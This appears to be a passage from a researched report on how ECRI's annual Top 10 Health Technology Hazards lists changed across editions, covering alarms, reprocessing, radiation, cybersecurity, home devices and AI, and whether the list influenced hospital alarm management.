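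If this group scores the hazards, it should write down its weights and then rank the hazards again with a different set. If two hazards change places, as A and B do above, the group can't use the scores to decide which should come first. It can then decide openly whether it cares more about preventing a rare death or many lesser injuries.

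## What 19 editions show: hazards that entered, left and returned

ECRI starts each year's list afresh from new nominations, Rob Schluth told Commins (2015) for *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards in Hospitals*, so a hazard that reappears has been selected again. Poorly cleaned devices and mismanaged alarms have appeared most often. Radiation was on every early list but now appears less often, while cybersecurity, care at home and AI have become regular topics.

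### Reconstructing the first list

Press reports on the second edition contain enough detail to reconstruct the first. HealthLeaders Media named five hazards as new for 2009, so the other five on that list must have carried over from 2008. CBS News named the five that had dropped off. Together they make ten:

- Five stayed: alarms, needlesticks and other sharps injuries, surgical fires, radiation from CT scans, and burns in MRI scanners.
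- Five left: burns during electrosurgery, failures of casters (the wheels on equipment), errors in programming infusion pumps, blood pressure monitors misconnected to intravenous (IV) lines, and radiotherapy errors.

ECRI's original titles may have been different. The order is also unknown, except that Schluth said alarms came first or second in every edition up to 2016.

A later count by ECRI supports the reconstruction. In an article for TechNation, ECRI said that eight of the ten editions before 2018 had covered contaminated endoscopes and other reusable devices. These devices are on all eight lists from 2010 to 2017 and on neither of the first two.

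### The hazards ranked first

| Edition | First-ranked hazard |
|---|---|
| 2008 | Unknown (alarms were first or second) |
| 2009 | Alarms |
| 2010 | Cross-contamination from flexible endoscopes |
| 2011 | Dose errors in radiotherapy |
| 2012 | Alarms |
| 2013 | Alarms |
| 2014 | Alarms |
| 2015 | Alarms, specifically how hospitals configure them |
| 2016 | Inadequate cleaning of flexible endoscopes |
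| 2017 | Infusion errors |
| 2018 | Ransomware and other cybersecurity threats |
| 2019 | Hackers exploiting remote access to hospital systems |
| 2020 | Misuse of surgical staplers |
| 2021 | Managing devices with emergency authorization for COVID-19 |
| 2022 | Cybersecurity attacks |
| 2023 | Gaps in recalls of devices used at home |
| 2024 | Medical devices that are hard to use at home |
| 2025 | AI-enabled health technologies |
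| 2026 | Misuse of AI chatbots |

ECRI's announcements confirm the less familiar entries. ECRI (2017) ranked ransomware first for 2018, and ECRI (2018) ranked remote-access hacking first for 2019. The 2021 and 2022 entries come from ECRI's *Safety Leader Lists Provider Management of Medical Devices* (2021) and ECRI (2022). No 2027 edition had appeared by early December 2026.

Up to 2017, every known first-place hazard was a problem with equipment that hospital staff use on patients. Since then, surgical staplers have been the only first-place hazard that clearly fits that description.

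The pandemic directly affected seven of the ten hazards in the 2021 edition, according to MedTech Intelligence's *COVID-19 Introduces New Risks, Hazards in Health Tech*. During an emergency, the FDA can allow products on a lower standard of evidence and withdraw its permission at any time, so hospitals had to keep checking which products they could still use. Alarms and endoscopes were both missing from the list that year, but their absence is poor evidence that either had become safer.

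### Counting hazards by family

For each family of hazards, the count below is the number of editions with at least one entry that clearly belongs to it. An entry can count toward two families. For example, insecure connected devices in patients' homes, ranked seventh for 2020, count as both cybersecurity and home use.

The table covers the 17 editions that have a complete list, including the reconstructed list for 2008. It leaves out 2024 and 2025.

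| Family | 2008–2013 (6 editions) | 2014–2019 (6 editions) | 2020–2023 and 2026 (5 editions) | Total (17 editions) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reprocessing | 4 | 6 | 4 | 14 |
| Alarms | 6 | 6 | 1 | 13 |
| Health records and device connectivity | 4 | 5 | 4 | 13 |
| Radiation | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Infusion pumps | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Cybersecurity | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Tubing misconnections | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
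| Home-use devices | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| AI | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Where ECRI's announcements don't give all ten entries, the count relies on lists reprinted by others. These include HealthLeaders' *10 Most Hazardous Technologies in Healthcare* (2009) for 2010, AuntMinnie's *Radiation therapy overdoses top ECRI's technology hazard list* for 2011, Dahlby's *ECRI Institute Publishes Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2013* (2013), and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *10 health tech hazards that could kill you* for 2016. The 2018 list comes from HIT Consultant's *Ransomware Tops ECRI Institute's 2018 Top 10 Health Technology Hazards List* (2017), and the 2019 list comes from Miliard's *Cybersecurity tops ECRI's list of Top 10 Health Technology Hazards*.

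Some entries could be classified either way. The count includes mixed-up IV lines (2015) under tubing misconnections, but leaves heart monitoring that overloads clinicians (2023) out of alarm hazards and ultraviolet disinfection devices (2021) out of reprocessing. Counting the heart monitoring entry would raise alarms to 14 editions, level with reprocessing, so a difference of one or two editions means little.

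The larger differences are more reliable. Radiation was on every list up to 2015 but on none of the complete lists after 2018. Cybersecurity has been on every complete list since 2018. Including the two omitted editions would strengthen the recent trends, because both listed AI and home-use devices, and the 2025 edition also listed cybersecurity.

### From hospital equipment to software, supplies and homes

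Most entries on the 2009 list concerned one type of equipment used in one setting, such as injectors that could push air into a patient's blood during a heart scan. The following year, ECRI added problems with computerized equipment, ranking them seventh. It was concerned about how devices interact as well as about problems within each device.

ECRI's examples show why such problems are hard to assign to one device, since each product might have passed a test on its own. *Alarms, CT scanners and infusion pumps top 10 most hazardous health tech* (Nafziger, 2011) describes a case from the 2012 edition in which an upgrade to a hospital's patient monitors shut down a connected system for giving medication. In a case from the 2014 edition, a Windows 7 upgrade stopped a hospital's fetal monitors from displaying remotely.

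Cyberattacks entered the list in ninth place for 2015 and rose to first place for 2018. For the 2019 edition, ECRI said it had published 50 cybersecurity alerts and problem reports in 18 months, a major increase. For 2022, it counted 173 alerts about medical devices in five years. Both figures come to about 35 a year. ECRI may have counted different things each time, but these figures don't show that alerts kept rising after cybersecurity reached first place.

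ECRI's concern about recalls also shifted from hospitals to patients at home. ECRI (2014) first listed recalls in the 2015 edition, in tenth place, because hospitals were struggling to keep up with them. The FDA had reported 1,190 device recalls in 2012, up from 604 in 2003. The top hazard for 2023 was that recall notices confused patients at home or didn't reach them, and the fourth hazard for 2026 is a version of this problem for diabetes devices. Fixing a hospital's tracking system wouldn't necessarily protect these patients.

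Supply problems became prominent during the pandemic. Shortages ranked second on the 2022 list, and inadequate emergency stockpiles ranked fourth. Defective single-use devices appeared on the 2023 list, and substandard and falsified products on the 2026 list. These hazards begin before a product reaches a ward, so training the nurses who use it is of limited help.

Home-use devices first appeared on the 2012 list, in tenth place. About 7.6 million Americans used medical devices at home at the time. The category did not return until 2020, when Schabacker said that problems once confined to hospitals had spread to clinics and homes.

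ECRI also looks for problems that hospitals are neglecting, so a change in the list's subject matter may partly reflect ECRI's search for new topics. Some old problems have persisted, such as tubing misconnections, which were on the first list and are fifth for 2026. When ECRI listed them for 2012, an international standards body was still working on a safer feeding connector. By 2018 safer connectors were available but hospitals were slow to adopt them, and that is still the hazard for 2026.

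### How AI reached first place

AI appeared on the list well before it reached the top. ECRI ranked AI in diagnostic imaging eighth for 2021 because it might misrepresent certain groups of patients. The seventh hazard for 2022 was that AI used to reconstruct scans can distort the images doctors rely on. None of the ten hazards for 2023 concerned AI.

AI returned in fifth place for 2024, over concern that hospitals had too little control over how they adopted and used it. It ranked first for 2025, under the broad title "Risks with AI-enabled health technologies". One concern in ECRI's *Artificial intelligence tops 2025 health technology hazards list* was again that results could vary between groups of patients. The 2026 entry is about general-purpose chatbots.

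ECRI's AI entries covered different hazards as they rose from eighth to first, so the rise doesn't show one danger getting steadily worse. The subject moved from particular imaging tools to hospital oversight, then to AI in health care generally, and finally to products that anyone can use. The two entries that ranked first cover different hazards, and both predate ECRI's reporting pathway for AI errors, so their rankings can't have rested mainly on a large collection of incident reports.

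### Why leaving the list doesn't mean a problem is solved

Infusion pumps are the clearest case. ECRI dropped programming errors from its 2009 list and left infusion pumps off its 2010 list too. But the FDA received reports of about 710 deaths involving these pumps between 2005 and 2009, according to *ECRI Announces Top 10 Healthcare Technology Hazards* (Clark, 2013). The reports don't prove that the pumps caused the deaths, but the problem had not gone away.

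Pumps returned in seventh place for 2011, because some patients who used them to control their own painkillers received too much. They were third for 2012 and second for the next two years. They then missed two editions before coming first for 2017. Staff could have averted the incidents ECRI investigated by taking basic steps, according to *The Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2017* (2017): noticing damaged parts, using the clamp on the tubing properly and watching for unexpected flow.

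Surgical items left inside patients have a similar history. ECRI listed them for 2009 and 2010, then omitted them from the next three editions. In *Alarms #1 tech risk despite focus, according to ECRI* (2013), Schluth said hospitals had asked ECRI to investigate nine such cases since it last listed the topic. Pennsylvania's reporting system recorded 452 retained items in 2011, a third of which harmed the patient. ECRI returned the hazard to the list for 2014, in tenth place, and ranked retained surgical sponges third for 2019.

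ECRI sometimes drops a hazard because other people are already working on it. Defibrillator failures ranked tenth on the 2011 list and were gone a year later, after a public workshop with the FDA had helped address them. ECRI's Keller told Nafziger that they were still important, but that the topics replacing them were more critical and many hospitals gave those topics too little priority. Their removal was not a reason for hospitals to stop checking defibrillators.

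Burns from electrosurgery took even longer to return to the list. They dropped off after the first edition and came back in the 2018 edition, when the problem was that surgeons weren't putting the active electrode safely in its holster. They appeared again for 2023 and 2024. In several of the cases behind the 2024 entry, clinicians hadn't known that a certain type of return electrode could cause burns, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *ECRI Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2024* (2024).

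### How wording affects the trends

ECRI can make a hazard look more or less common on the list by changing how broadly it defines an entry. For 2015 it narrowed its top entry from alarms in general to the way hospitals configure them, and gave fifth place to ventilator disconnections that staff miss because of alarm problems. Schluth said the ventilator problem could have been part of the first entry, but ECRI "didn't want to dilute the issue", according to *Top 10 tech hazards include new worries*. The number of alarm entries therefore rose from one to two that year because of an editorial decision.

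Radiation shows the same effect. ECRI listed radiotherapy errors and CT scans separately for 2011, then combined them for 2012. For 2014 it again had two entries, this time on CT scans of children and on the exposure of staff in operating rooms with built-in X-ray equipment. The table above counts editions instead of entries, so splitting a topic doesn't change the count, but this method can't correct for a topic becoming broader or narrower.

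For the same reason, a "new" hazard may be closely related to an earlier one. Commins reported that eight of the ten hazards for 2016 were new, but Schluth acknowledged that some were related to earlier topics. For instance, the 2014 and 2015 lists included poor training in robotic surgery, and the 2016 list included poor training in operating room technology as a whole.

Entry titles can mislead researchers too. Alarm fatigue is the tendency of staff to stop responding when alarms sound too often. The review *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* states that ECRI took up the subject only in 2020. That is the year "overload" appeared in the title of ECRI's alarm entry, but ECRI had described staff becoming desensitized to alarms in the 2011 edition, and CBS News reported the same concern in the 2009 edition.

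### Did the list change how hospitals handle alarms?

Alarms are a good test of the list's influence because ECRI ranked them first or second for years before the Joint Commission acted. The main events were:

- **February 2010:** The Boston Globe reported the death of a patient after a critical monitor alarm had been off.
- **October 2011:** ECRI, the Joint Commission, the FDA and two professional bodies held a summit on alarms.
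- **November 2011:** ECRI ranked alarms first for 2012. It did so again for each of the next three editions.
- **April 2013:** The Joint Commission issued an alert to hospitals, citing 98 alarm-related events. Of these, 80 ended in death and 13 in permanent loss of function.
- **2014:** Alarm management became one of the Joint Commission's national safety goals.
- **November 2015:** ECRI moved alarms down to second place for 2016.

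This order of events shows that ECRI wasn't simply following the Joint Commission when it first ranked alarms highly. It is also what one would expect if the list helped persuade the Joint Commission to act. But the Joint Commission had its own reports of deaths, and the press had covered the problem. The Joint Commission had also discussed alarms with ECRI at the summit, so ECRI's experts could have influenced it without the list.

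Official attention could also have influenced the list, since it counts toward a hazard's public profile. ECRI mentioned the Joint Commission's goal when it ranked alarms first for 2015, and the goal may have helped keep them there.

ECRI's own staff made fairly modest claims about the list's effect. Schluth called it "really validating" that others shared ECRI's concern, but did not say the list caused their actions. Keller told Clark he believed the list had helped health care organizations focus on important problems, but he also said hospitals hadn't paid close enough attention to technology safety during his 29 years at ECRI.

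When alarms fell to second place, Schluth said many hospitals had done good work on them, and he gave credit to the Joint Commission's goal. That is plausible, since hospitals need accreditation but can ignore ECRI's list. But he gave no before-and-after injury figures and did not think the hazard had become less important, so the lower rank is not evidence that fewer patients were dying.

No published study appears to have tested whether the list changes hospital practice or reduces harm. The review of alarm fatigue cites the list only as background. A good test would compare hazards that narrowly made the list with those that narrowly missed it, and check whether hospitals then did more about the listed ones. Researchers would need ECRI's vote totals and the names of the topics it rejected to run this test.
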